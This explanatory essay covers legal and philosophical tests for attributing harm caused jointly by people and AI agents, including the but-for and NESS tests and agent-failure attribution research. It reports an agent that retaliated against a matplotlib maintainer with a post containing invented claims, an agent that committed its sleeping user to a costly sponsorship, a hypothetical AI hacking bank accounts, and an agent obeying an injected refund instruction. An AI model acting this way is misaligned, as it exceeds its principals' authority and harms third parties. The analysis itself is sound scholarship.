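# How to attribute harm caused jointly by people and AI systems

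## Harms that need both a human decision and an AI system's own behavior

Attributing a harm means establishing what caused it and who is responsible for it. Lawyers and philosophers have long had tests for harms with several human causes. Those tests are harder to apply to harms involving AI agents, which are programs that plan and act over many steps with little supervision. An agent can take a harmful course of action that nobody asked for, but that it could not have taken unless a person had started it. Forecasters who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe face the same difficulty when they must decide whether to count an event with both a human cause and an AI cause as human misuse or AI failure.

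### The February 2026 incident

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a code contribution from an AI agent with the account name MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on one's own computer. Closing the contribution was routine. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* explains that the project accepts new code only if a human who understands the change vouches for it.

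The agent kept a log of the next two hours, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). According to the log, the agent searched Shambaugh's past contributions and found at least seven accepted speed improvements of the same type as the rejected one. One of them had made the code 25% faster, while the agent's own change offered 36%. The agent used these findings to accuse Shambaugh of hypocrisy. Under the heading "Counterattack", the log lists a "scathing" post on the agent's website and a comment on the closed contribution that linked to it. The post was about 1,100 words long, accused Shambaugh of insecurity and prejudice, and presented invented details as fact. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

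The operator had decided much of how the agent worked, according to an anonymous statement that Shambaugh published after the operator came forward six days later. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes, check for mentions on a schedule, respond to issues and blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". A personality file in plain English described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. The file also contained an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, and the operator does not know when the line about standing down was added. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up.

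This claim comes from someone nobody has identified. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the post on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. The best evidence for autonomy is the account's activity record. Shambaugh found that the post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, longer than a person could keep typing. But the record doesn't rule out that the operator gave one short instruction during that time.

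If the most likely account is right, the attack depended on both the operator's standing permissions and what the agent did with them. Without those permissions, the agent would have had no website and would not have been routinely answering critics unsupervised. But the agent could have used the same permissions to publish an ordinary post about array functions.

### The bank case and the grid case

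Real incidents come with missing facts, so two invented cases are more convenient for working out how causes combine.

The bank case comes from an experiment on how people judge AI-related harm, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026). In the case, a user named Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", without mentioning a bank or a crime. The system weighs various options, decides that breaking into bank accounts is best, and hacks hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank. The bank and its clients lose millions of dollars.

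This is a case of joint necessity: the harm needed both the human's act and the AI's act (harm = human AND AI). The system would have had no task that required money without Brown's request, and that request would have been harmless if the system had not chosen the means it did. The formula can include more than two terms. The bank's security flaws were also necessary, and in another version of the story Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger.

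The grid case has a different structure, called overdetermination, in which each act is enough to cause the harm and both take effect. An attacker directs one AI system to black out a power grid, while a second AI system, unconnected to the attacker and unprompted by anyone, attacks the same grid. Both sets of commands reach the control equipment at the same moment, and either set alone would have caused the blackout. Here harm = human OR AI, so removing only the attacker or only the second AI system would not prevent the blackout, but removing both would.

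The attacker also needed an AI, so the full formula is (attacker AND first AI) OR second AI. The short version treats the first AI as the attacker's instrument, which is fair as long as that system does only what the attacker ordered. If it goes beyond those orders, for example by spreading to a neighboring grid, the extra damage is a separate joint-necessity case.

In a variant of this case, the attacker's commands arrive at 2:00 and shut down the grid, and the second AI's commands arrive at 2:05, when there is nothing left to switch off. This is called preemption: each act was enough to cause the harm, but one caused it before the other could. Most people will readily say that the attacker caused this blackout and that the second AI only would have. Yet removing one act at a time gives almost the same result as in the overdetermination case, since without the attacker the city would still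 lose power five minutes later. Apart from that delay, the two cases differ in how the harm actually came about, which a test based only on what would have happened otherwise, such as the law's usual but-for test, will tend to miss.

The order of actions also matters for joint necessity, because whoever acts last usually has the last chance to stop the harm. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses real examples in which the AI acted last and others in which the human did. In one where the AI acted last, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he was asleep and couldn't object, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

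The order was reversed in *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in a New York federal court in 2023, where the AI system acted first and humans acted last. ChatGPT produced judicial opinions that did not exist, and lawyers cited them in a brief. The lawyers had time to look the opinions up before filing, and they kept defending them after others had questioned whether they existed.

Such chains can also alternate between human and AI actions. In the matplotlib incident, an operator set up an agent, the agent offered code, a maintainer refused it, and the agent attacked the maintainer. The table lists the simple forms. In its last two rows, the human's and the AI system's acts were both necessary for the harm, and the description includes their order.

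| Structure | How the harm depends on the acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Joint necessity | Human AND AI: without either act, no harm | Bank case: a request for money, and the agent's decision to hack accounts |
| Overdetermination | Human OR AI: each act is enough, and both take effect | Grid case: two attacks land at the same moment |
| Preemption | Each act is enough, but one does the work first | Grid case with the second attack five minutes late |
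| Chain, AI acts last | A person starts things off; the AI takes the harmful step | An agent commits its sleeping user to a sponsorship in Davos |
| Chain, human acts last | The AI supplies something; a person takes the harmful step | Lawyers file a brief that cites invented opinions |

### Four questions that need separate answers

Much disagreement about cases like these comes from people answering different questions while believing they are answering the same one.

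*What in fact caused the harm?* A factual cause is anything that contributed to a harm, whether or not anyone should answer for it, so the standard is easy to meet. Shambaugh, the maintainer, refused the agent's code. That refusal was a factual cause of the agent's attack on Shambaugh, because the agent would have had nothing to retaliate against if Shambaugh had accepted the code. This doesn't mean Shambaugh did anything wrong.

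The law holds people liable for only some of the harms they help cause. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes the usual requirements for causation. The harm must not have occurred but for the defendant's conduct, it must have been a reasonably foreseeable result of that conduct, and no unconnected event can have broken the chain of causation. Even when these are met, a claim in negligence can fail. The Commission imagines a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, although its makers had designed it to recognize people and had tested it exhaustively. Putting the robot on sale was a cause of the injury, but if the makers took all reasonable precautions, they breached no duty and would not be liable in negligence.

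Responsibility, blame and liability are easily confused here. Responsibility is the general term for having to answer for a harm, morally or legally. Blame is moral reproach, and it depends on what the party knew, intended or carelessly ignored. Liability is the legal consequence, such as a duty to pay damages. A manufacturer may be liable for a defective product even if no one there behaved badly. Someone who starts an AI agent and never checks on it may deserve blame even if, by luck, no harm follows and no one can sue. In their experiments, Carro and Lagnado asked participants to score cause and blame separately, each from 0 to 100.

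Several parties may share responsibility for one harm: the developer who built the AI system, the deployer who put it into service, and the user who gave it the task. The operator of MJ Rathbun was both deployer and user. Causation alone doesn't determine each party's share. In a joint-necessity case, every act was indispensable, so it makes little sense to call Brown's request 40% indispensable. A court can still divide liability 40 to 60, but it needs another basis, such as fault or control. Yao, for instance, would make the liability of MJ Rathbun's operator depend partly on how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted.

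*Under which risk source does the event count?* This one belongs to forecasters and to the people who keep incident statistics. A risk source is a category, such as misuse or misalignment, to which they assign the probability of a catastrophe. Four categories come up most often:

- Misuse is harm that comes from a person using an AI system for a harmful purpose.
- Misalignment is harm that comes from an AI system pursuing something its developers or users did not intend.
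- An accident is harm that comes from an error or malfunction, where no person meant harm and the system was not pursuing an unintended aim.
- Structural risk is harm that comes from the way AI changes the incentives and pressures on many actors at once, as when competitors cut back on testing because each fears that the others will release first.

Usage is not settled, and some writers count misalignment as a type of accident.

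By these definitions the bank case is misalignment, because Brown wanted money and the system pursued it by theft. In another version by Carro and Lagnado, Brown tells the system to infiltrate the bank's accounts, which is misuse. The matplotlib incident is misalignment if the operator's denial is true and misuse if the operator secretly ordered the attack, so Shambaugh's 75% and 20% are in effect estimates of how likely each category is. More evidence could settle that question, but it would not settle the grid case, because two people can agree on every command, timestamp and motive and still disagree about whether to record the blackout as misuse, misalignment, both, or half of each.

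Such choices can shape published figures. In MIT's incident tracker, the malicious actors domain has the most reports, followed by the domain that covers AI system safety and failures. MIT also reports that the share of incidents attributed to humans rather than to AI rose every year from 2021 to 2025. For incidents with both human and AI causes, these figures depend on the coder's decision as well as on what happened.

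### Why an AI is an awkward cause

The law usually deals with causes that can choose and pay, such as people and companies, or with causes that can do neither, such as storms. An AI agent can choose but can't pay. In the bank case, the user set the goal, and the system compared options and picked a method, much as a hired contractor would. But unlike a contractor, an AI system has no legal personality, as the Law Commission points out, so it can't be sued or prosecuted. A victim has to find a liable person or company behind the system, and if there is none, the result is what the Commission calls a liability gap. How often that will happen is open to dispute. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded in July 2026 that existing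 law can largely deal with such harms.

Even where the law is adequate, someone has to find the defendant. MJ Rathbun ran on a private machine with its own accounts, and its operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists an unknown person and MJ Rathbun itself as the system's alleged deployers. The only sanction available against the agent was to switch it off, which would not compensate anyone. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account has since gone inactive.

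## The but-for test and the problem of what to compare with

Courts usually use the but-for test to decide what in fact caused a harm. Under this test, X caused the harm if it would not have happened without X. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of an American casebook on injury law, describes the test as a subtraction. The court removes the conduct in question from the story and considers whether the injury would still have happened.

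Subtracting an event gets confusing when it leads to others, because it isn't obvious what else to remove. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018) reviews an exact method from computer science. It describes a case with variables, which are 1 if something happened and 0 if it did not, and equations, which give the value of one variable from the values of others. In Halpern's example, a forest burns after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. If either would have been enough, the value for fire is the larger of the values for lightning and the match. If the wood was so wet that it took both, the value for fire is the smaller. To find out what would have happened without the match, we set the match to 0, ignore whatever made the arsonist drop it, keep every other equation, and work out the value for fire again. Halpern calls this an intervention.

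The wet forest has the same structure as the bank case. Let R stand for Brown's request for quick money, C for the system's choice to hack accounts, and H for the bank's loss:

H = min(R, C)

In the actual case, Brown's request (R) and the choice (C) both equal 1, so the harm (H) equals 1. Setting R to 0 gives H = 0. Setting C to 0 also gives H = 0, even though R stays at 1. Both the request and the choice therefore pass the but-for test.

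The test has only two results, pass and fail, so it can't rank Brown above or below the system. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports the same limit in software for finding the step where an AI agent went wrong. When a failure required two bad steps, undoing either one removed the whole failure. Each step looked fully responsible, so their effects added up to about twice the actual harm.

In the grid case either attack was enough, so the equation takes the larger value. With A for the attacker's commands, S for the second AI's commands and H for the blackout:

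H = max(A, S)

A and S are both 1. If either is set to 0, the other is still 1 and the city still loses power. Neither attack passes the but-for test, so on a literal reading neither caused the blackout, even though it would not have happened if neither attack had occurred. Courts don't accept this result. According to CALI, many instead ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, a standard critics find too flexible. The NESS test fixes the problem more precisely, by counting something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm.

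### Four baselines for the AI's part

Setting C to 0 in the bank case means that the system did not choose to hack accounts. It does not specify what the system did instead, or whether Brown had an AI system at all. Someone has to choose this alternative, called the baseline, and the verdict can depend on it.

The table applies four baselines to the bank case and to the version in which Brown orders the break-in. The results depend on these assumptions. Brown can't hack a bank alone. The system's main rival would have hacked the same accounts in both versions. A human hired to make money would have stayed within the law, but if Brown had looked for a thief, Brown would have found one.

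| Baseline for the AI's part | Brown asks only for money | Brown orders the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, and nobody in its place | No theft, so the AI made the difference | No theft, so the AI made the difference |
| An AI that kept to what its user wanted | No theft, so the AI made the difference | Theft anyway |
| Another available model | Theft anyway | Theft anyway |
| A human doing the task | No theft, so the AI made the difference | Theft anyway |

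The right baseline depends on the decision it informs. A regulator deciding whether to allow such agents at all needs to know what happens without them. A company replacing staff with agents needs to compare them with the staff, who also made mistakes. The AI that kept to its instructions is the useful baseline for anyone worried about misalignment, because any harm that disappears under that baseline came from the system departing from what its user wanted.

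Comparing a system with another available model is a poor basis for liability, though it may help a customer choose a product. If two developers both sell systems that would have hacked the bank, each can argue that Brown would otherwise have used the other's. By that test, neither system made a difference, and the bank has nobody to sue. This is a commercial version of the preemption problem, since the developer whose system did the damage avoids liability because of a backup that was never used.

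Engineers who study failing agents also have to choose a baseline. Shah's software can let the same model take a decision again, force a particular action, or swap in another model from that point on. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares each step with a corrected one, and counts a step as decisive if replacing it with a feasible right action would have turned failure into success. These baselines can give opposite answers about the same decision. If an agent steals every time it gets the chance, letting it decide again produces another theft, so its decision appears to have had no effect. But the decision appears decisive when the theft is replaced with a lawful action, because that prevents the loss. When the baseline is another run of the same model, the more reliably a system misbehaves, the less effect its decisions appear to have.

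### Removing only the wrongful part

In negligence cases, the law narrows the choice of comparison. The court considers what would have happened if only the unreasonable part of the defendant's conduct were removed and the rest stayed the same.

*Garrison v. Deschutes County*, which the Supreme Court of Oregon decided in 2002, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Gary Garrison was unloading rubbish at a county waste station, where vehicles backed up to the edge of a 14.5-foot drop. He swung down from the back of a pickup, fell over the edge and was severely injured. The Garrisons sued, partly because no sign warned of the drop. But both had used the station before, knew about the drop, and had discussed the need to be careful. The court held that the missing warning had not caused the fall, since a sign would have added nothing to what they knew. The proper comparison was with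 the same station plus a sign. If the court had instead imagined the site without the station, the county would have been a cause of the fall, because there would have been no edge to fall from.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that skips security tests, as in one of Carro and Lagnado's versions of the bank case. The baseline is the same AI system after proper testing, not a world without the system, because releasing an AI system is not in itself wrongful. The bank then has to show that the tests would have revealed the danger and that the developer would have fixed it. If the tests would have missed it, the developer's carelessness made no difference to the outcome.

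The rule also benefits users. Wanting money quickly, as Brown did, is not wrongful. At most, a court might find that a careful user would have added "by lawful means only" or approved the plan before the system carried it out. The causal question is then whether the system would have obeyed the added instruction, or whether Brown would have spotted the theft in the plan. For the operator of MJ Rathbun, the comparison would be with an agent that did the same work but could not publish a post without approval.

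An AI system has no legal duties, so someone has to write a standard of conduct before the test can remove the wrongful part of what the system did. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, measured how much the choice of standard matters, using a system for auditing harm caused by groups of AI agents. When they changed only the standard and kept the causal facts of each incident fixed, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of incidents.

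### When the AI only raised the odds

Often nobody can tell whether a particular harm would have happened without the AI system. The only available evidence may be that harms of that kind happen more often with AI than without it.

Suppose that 5% of firms lose money to an unauthorized payment in a given year, and that among firms using a certain AI payment agent the figure is 12%. Of 100 firms with the agent, 12 suffer a loss. Five would have suffered one anyway, which leaves seven losses due to the agent. For one of the 12, picked at random, the probability that the agent made the difference is 7/12, or 58%. In general:

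probability of causation = (risk with AI − risk without AI) / risk with AI

American civil courts usually require a claimant to show that causation is more likely than not, or above 50%. The firm succeeds at 58%. If the risk with the agent were 9%, the probability would be 4/9, or 44%, and the firm would fail. The firm succeeds only if the risk with the agent is more than 10%, double the 5% risk without it.

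This line has harsh effects when many people suffer the same harm. Suppose that 10,000 firms use the agent. If the risk of loss is 12%, all 1,200 firms with losses can recover damages, although 500 of them would have lost money anyway. If the risk is 9%, none of the 900 firms with losses can recover damages, although the agent caused 400 of the losses.

The formula also depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook:

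- The firms with and without the agent must be otherwise alike. If large firms adopt agents sooner and also attract more thieves, part of the extra risk comes from their size.
- The agent must never prevent a loss that would otherwise have occurred. Suppose that at the 9% rate the agent blocks one of the five old losses. Then only four of the nine losses would have happened anyway and the agent caused five, so the probability is 5/9, or 56%, and the claim succeeds.
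- The firm in court must be typical of the group. If its records show that the agent never touched the disputed payment, the group figures are irrelevant.

The two rates alone can't show whether the agent prevents any losses. So if the groups are otherwise alike, 58% and 44% are minimum figures, and a defendant who presents 44% as the exact probability is claiming too much.

The choice of baseline also matters here because it determines the "risk without AI". If the alternative is a rival agent with a 9% loss rate, the probability in the 12% case falls from 7/12 to 3/12, or 25%. The formula measures only but-for causation, so it fails where the but-for test fails. In the grid case, the chance of a blackout is 100% with or without the attacker, so the formula gives the attacker a probability of zero.

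Courts have sometimes relaxed the standard where it would leave an innocent victim with nothing. In *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case reprinted by CALI, two hunters carelessly fired toward a companion, and one pellet hit him in the eye. It could have come from either gun, so the chance that each hunter had fired it was no better than even. The court held both liable and left each to prove that the other had fired the pellet. A similar case could arise if two vendors' agents both had careless access to a database, one of them wiped it, and no record showed which. The grid case is different because everyone knows exactly what both attackers did, whereas nobody knew which hunter's pellet hit the companion.

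### Proving what an agent would have done

In *Garrison*, the couple's testimony settled what a warning would have changed. An AI agent can also explain its behavior, but the explanation is another output and may not match the process that led to the act. Looking inside the model doesn't help much yet. Jin and colleagues checked whether a language model's internal activity could be used to identify the step that ruined a task, but the raw activity at that step looked much like the activity at the other steps.

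Outputs also vary between runs, partly because most systems are designed to pick their words with some randomness. Shah points out that models running on a provider's servers can vary even with that randomness turned off, because tiny rounding differences depend on how the server groups requests. The question in the bank case is therefore how often the system would have hacked accounts. An investigator could give it Brown's request several hundred times in a simulated bank, with and without the words "by lawful means only". If it hacked accounts in 12% of runs without those words and in 5% with them, the probability that leaving them out made the difference would again be 58%, on the same assumptions.

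Rerunning a failure requires a record of what happened. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how much the quality of that record matters, using 220 failed runs from three agent systems working on research and programming tasks. Experts marked the component responsible for each failure and the decisive step. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their first independent labels scored 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, and they settled uncertain cases together. AI investigators then tried to identify the same components and steps. With full logs, including the instructions and messages each component received, the standard investigator named the right component in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. With only the components' outputs, the figures fell to 54% and 17%, so an operator who keeps only the outputs loses much of the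 evidence.

Newer methods do better, but not well enough for a court to rely on them alone. Zhang, Yin and colleagues reported in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) that their best method found the decisive step in 14% of cases. In October 2026, the method of Jin and colleagues found it in 45% of the automatically built systems in the same collection and 33% of the handcrafted ones. Their method reached 91% on a much larger collection from *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026). Liu, Xi and colleagues built that collection by replaying the start of successful runs and then inserting a single failure. The 91% figure is a poor guide to real incidents because the failures were planted and Jin and colleagues had trained their method on other examples from that collection.

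These scores also depend on a convention about what counts as the cause. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check facts, lets it through. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the decisive failure is the checker's, because the run could still have recovered until the checker let the error through. Jin and colleagues look for the earliest step whose correction would have saved the task, which here is the invention. An investigator who understood the run perfectly could therefore still be marked wrong under one of these rules.

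Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object to verdicts based only on reading a finished log. A reader can see that an odd message came before a failure, but not whether the failure would have happened without it. They want investigators to restore the agent to a saved state, change only the suspected cause, and let it continue. This applies the intervention from the forest example to a real system. But in the study by Chen and colleagues, adding such reruns raised accuracy in identifying the decisive step only from 30% to 33%.

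Restoring an earlier state exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment at 24 points and restarted it from each, using a fixed script in place of an AI model and tools that failed at random. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 cases matched the original run. An investigator who compares copies only with one another can therefore fail to notice that they all differ from the original. In this experiment the differences changed the steps taken but not the final results, and nobody has measured how much they would matter with a real model making the choices.

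Even a faithful rerun has to be interpreted carefully. Shah gives the example of a support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to obey, and issues the refund. The refund is the harmful act, but the agent decided on it one step earlier. Redrawing an early, harmless step can also change the outcome, because every later decision is redrawn with it. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new draw could still have prevented the harm. So far Shah has checked the method only on small artificial models with known answers, and it doesn't cover tools with real side effects.

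Replay could produce only rough evidence about an incident like MJ Rathbun's, which involved several hosted models and possibly unrecorded instructions. An investigator could recreate the rejected contribution and count how often similar agents attack the maintainer. The result would bear on whether the personality file made an attack more likely, but it could not show what this agent would have done that day without the file.

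### Audita: a record designed for attribution

Audita, a system that Du and Chen presented in August 2026, tries to collect the evidence in advance. Every agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it is acting on. The system seals these messages into a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. After a harm, Audita first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, such as a second attack on a grid that is already down. It then works out which of the remaining messages made a difference and checks the result by rerunning the events without them. Each agent receives a degree of responsibility from 0 to 1. An agent whose removal alone would have prevented the harm gets 1, and two agents whose commands were each sufficient get 1/2 apiece. Audita's report lists separately whether each agent had a duty and whether it broke that duty, so an agent can be found careless,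 a cause of the harm, or both.

Du and Chen ran an experiment in which teams of language models solved school mathematics problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined their answers and a verifier. Du and Chen inserted faults, ran three sets of 480 cases, and measured how far each method's degrees of responsibility were from the true ones, so a perfect score was 0. An AI judge reading the log had an error of 0.589. Removing one step at a time, which is the but-for test in software, had an error of 0.408. Audita had an error of 0.170, and a version of it that never saw the correct answers to the problems did about as well, at 0.159. A method that must name one culprit cannot correctly attribute 138 of the 145 harmful incidents across the three sets, because in each of them a solver made a mistake and an aggregator failed to carry out a duty that would have prevented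 the harm.

Du and Chen also built simulated factory accidents, modeled on 42 public records of robot accidents. When either of two commands was enough to cause the accident, removing one command at a time had an error of 1.000, because it assigned both agents a responsibility of 0 when the true figure was 1/2 each. The but-for test clears both attackers in the grid case in the same way. Audita made no errors on these accidents. In 300 accidents where nobody was at fault, Audita assigned no blame, while the AI judges named a culprit every time, even though their instructions allowed the answer "NONE".

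The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because Du and Chen defined the true answers with the same theory of causation that Audita applies. On the failures collected by Zhang and colleagues, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in only 41% of cases, while AI judges did so in 41% to 51%.

The full system also needs conditions that many deployments lack. Investigators must be able to rerun the models exactly, agents must influence one another only through recorded messages, and signing keys must not be stolen. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the recorded messages, Audita blamed no innocent agent but missed part of the responsibility. A factory could meet these conditions if its owner insisted on them from the start, but a private operator running a bot at home has little reason to do so.

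### The EU's presumptions of defect and causation

Legislators can also help claimants by changing what they have to prove. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, does this for defective products, which now include software and AI systems. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it took all reasonable care, as the makers of the Law Commission's household robot did. According to the European Parliament's summary, the claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but can ask the court for access to relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds.

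*Defective by Design*, published by Mondaq and Chambers, explains the presumptions that ease this burden. Courts must presume a defect if the defendant refuses to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the type of harm that occurred, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in normal use. Once a defect is established, courts must presume that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. A broader rule applies to complex products. A claimant who faces "excessive difficulties" in proving defect or causation, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, only has to show that the defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

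For AI, the rule on complexity is probably the most important, since opaque models and unrepeatable runs clearly make causation technically difficult to prove. The disclosure rule gives companies a reason to keep good logs and hand them over. Courts still need a baseline when they apply the presumptions. Because the causal link runs from the defect to the damage, they compare the product with the same product without the defect, much as in *Garrison*. The directive doesn't define "likely" as a percentage, so it is unclear whether a claimant with a 44% probability of causation would benefit. National versions may also differ. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, notes that Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and that courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

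Member states must bring the rules into national law by December 9, 2026. The rules apply to products that go on the market or into service after December 8, a date the EU corrected in May. Many states are late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany has since finished too. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the German parliament passed the new law on October 8 and that the official gazette published it on October 27. Austria had only a ministry draft as of December 4.

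The directive would not help Zonda National Bank. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The rules also cover some damage to property and to privately used data, but not the millions the bank lost. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such rules, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split among EU lawmakers over bringing them back. For now, a bank in Zonda's position would have to rely on national law and prove causation with whatever logs it could obtain.

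## Necessary parts of sufficient sets: the NESS test and overdetermined harm

In the grid case, neither attack passes the but-for test, and better records would not change that. But the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") counts both attacks as causes of the blackout.

The idea came into law from philosophy. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, traces it to David Hume, who held that nobody directly perceives one event causing another. People rely instead on general laws, each of which specifies a set of conditions that together are enough for a result. John Stuart Mill added that one result can have several such sets, even on a single occasion. In 1959 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré turned these ideas into a test for lawyers. The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a similar idea in 1965, the INUS condition, which is an insufficient but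 necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In Mackie's example, a short circuit sets a house on fire. The short circuit would not have been enough without other conditions, those conditions would not have been enough without it, and the house could have caught fire in some other way.

Richard Wright, an American law professor, developed the NESS test in 1985. In his later, more careful wording, a condition contributed to a result if and only if some set of actual conditions was sufficient for the result and the condition was necessary for that sufficiency. The necessity requirement excludes irrelevant facts. If a woman wearing a pink hair ribbon carelessly starts a fire, the ribbon can be included in a set of conditions sufficient for the fire, but the set would be sufficient without it.

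Wright also extended the test to people who merely give another a reason or an opportunity to act, whom Hart and Honoré had excluded. This matters for AI because a prompt to an AI system does little more than that. Under Wright's version, Brown's request in the bank case is a cause, because the request, the system's choice to hack and the bank's security flaws make up the only sufficient set, and each is necessary to it. When there is only one sufficient set, the NESS test and the but-for test always agree.

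### The grid case, set by set

To apply the test to the grid case, start with the conditions that actually existed:

- A: the attacker orders a blackout.
- F: the first AI carries out such orders.
- S: the second AI sends its own commands to shut the grid down.
- G: the grid is running, and its equipment obeys commands.

Next, look for groups of these conditions that are enough for a blackout, and remove the members one at a time.

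- {A, F, G} is enough. Without A, the first AI has no order to carry out and the remaining two conditions leave the lights on. The attacker's order is therefore a cause, as is the first AI's obedience.
- {S, G} is enough. Without S, nothing happens to the grid, so the second AI's attack is also a cause.
- {A, F, S, G} is enough too, but neither A nor S is necessary to it, because removing one leaves the other attack in place.

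The but-for test applies only to the full set of facts, so it identifies neither attack as a cause. An act passes the NESS test if it is necessary to at least one sufficient set.

Courts reached similar results long before the test had a name. In *Corey v. Havener*, a 1902 Massachusetts case, two motorcyclists roared past a wagon at the same time, one on each side, and frightened the horse. The court held that each had contributed to the injury, without requiring proof that the noise of either motorcycle alone would have startled the horse.

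### When no single failure is enough

Some harms require several failures, and sometimes more failures occur than the harm requires. Suppose a hospital spreads its patient records over seven servers and can rebuild them from any three. The records can survive the loss of four servers but not five. One night, three technicians and four AI maintenance agents, all acting independently, each wipe a different server by mistake at the same moment.

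If any one of these mistakes had not happened, the other six would still have wiped six servers and destroyed the records, so no mistake passes the but-for test. Nor was any mistake enough by itself. But any five together were enough. The seven mistakes form 21 different groups of five, and each mistake belongs to 15 of them. Removing it from any of those groups leaves only four wipes, which the hospital could have survived. All seven mistakes are therefore causes under the NESS test, whether a person or an AI made them.

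In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case from 1904, 26 mills had fouled a creek, and each mill's share was too small to do any harm by itself. The court held that all of them had caused the injury. The server case would be different if the wipes had come one after another, because the fifth would have destroyed the records and the last two would have come too late to contribute.

Unequal contributions are harder to assess. Suppose the attacker disables 15 power plants, the second AI disables 13 others, and the grid fails once 14 are down. Only the attacker passes the but-for test. By Wright's reasoning the second AI is still a cause, because its 13 plants plus one of the attacker's are enough to bring down the grid, and that one plant alone is not. Halpern, using the same figures for two polluters, makes the answer depend on what the larger one could have done. If the attacker had a single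 switch that disabled all 15 plants or none, the attacker could not have disabled just one, so the second AI is not a cause. If the attacker could choose how many to disable, the second AI is a cause. Wright's answer seems better here, because the attacker did disable at least one plant, and the attacker's other options made no difference to what the second AI did to the grid.

### What "sufficient" has to mean

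Halpern's main objection uses one of Wright's own examples. Pamela drinks tea that Claire has poisoned, but David shoots Pamela dead before the poison takes effect. David's shot is clearly the cause of death. Yet the poisoning and Pamela's drinking the tea also seem to form a sufficient set for her death, with the poisoning as a necessary element.

Wright replies that the set is missing a condition, which is that Pamela is still alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern answers that adding this condition makes the set no more sufficient, because once Pamela has drunk the tea, she will either die of the poison or already be dead when it takes effect. And if her being alive belongs in the set, perhaps her lack of immunity and the absence of an antidote do too. Halpern concludes that the test needs a definition of "sufficient" and doesn't have one.

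Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, make the problem more precise. On one reading, conditions are sufficient for a result if the result follows from them and the laws of nature. On this reading, the length of a flagpole's shadow and the angle of the sun are sufficient for the pole's height, even though the shadow doesn't make the pole tall. The reading also fails when a collapsed bridge stops a ship from reaching port and a second bridge farther along has collapsed too. Wright holds that the second collapse was not a cause, since the ship never got that far, but Fumerton and Kress point out that this collapse is enough to infer that the ship won't arrive.

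The late version of the grid case raises the same difficulty. The attacker's commands cut the power at 2:00, and the second AI's commands arrive at 2:05. An engineer who knew only about the second set of commands could infer that the city would be dark at 2:06. If sufficiency requires only that such an inference be possible, the second AI caused a blackout that had begun before its commands arrived.

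Wright accepted that the test needed a more explicit sense of sufficiency and supplied one. The conditions must complete a causal law, which runs only from causes to effects, and every condition in the law must actually have been present. A law about fires destroying houses includes the condition that the house is still standing when the fire arrives. A law about commands shutting down a grid likewise includes the condition that the grid is live, which it was not at 2:05.

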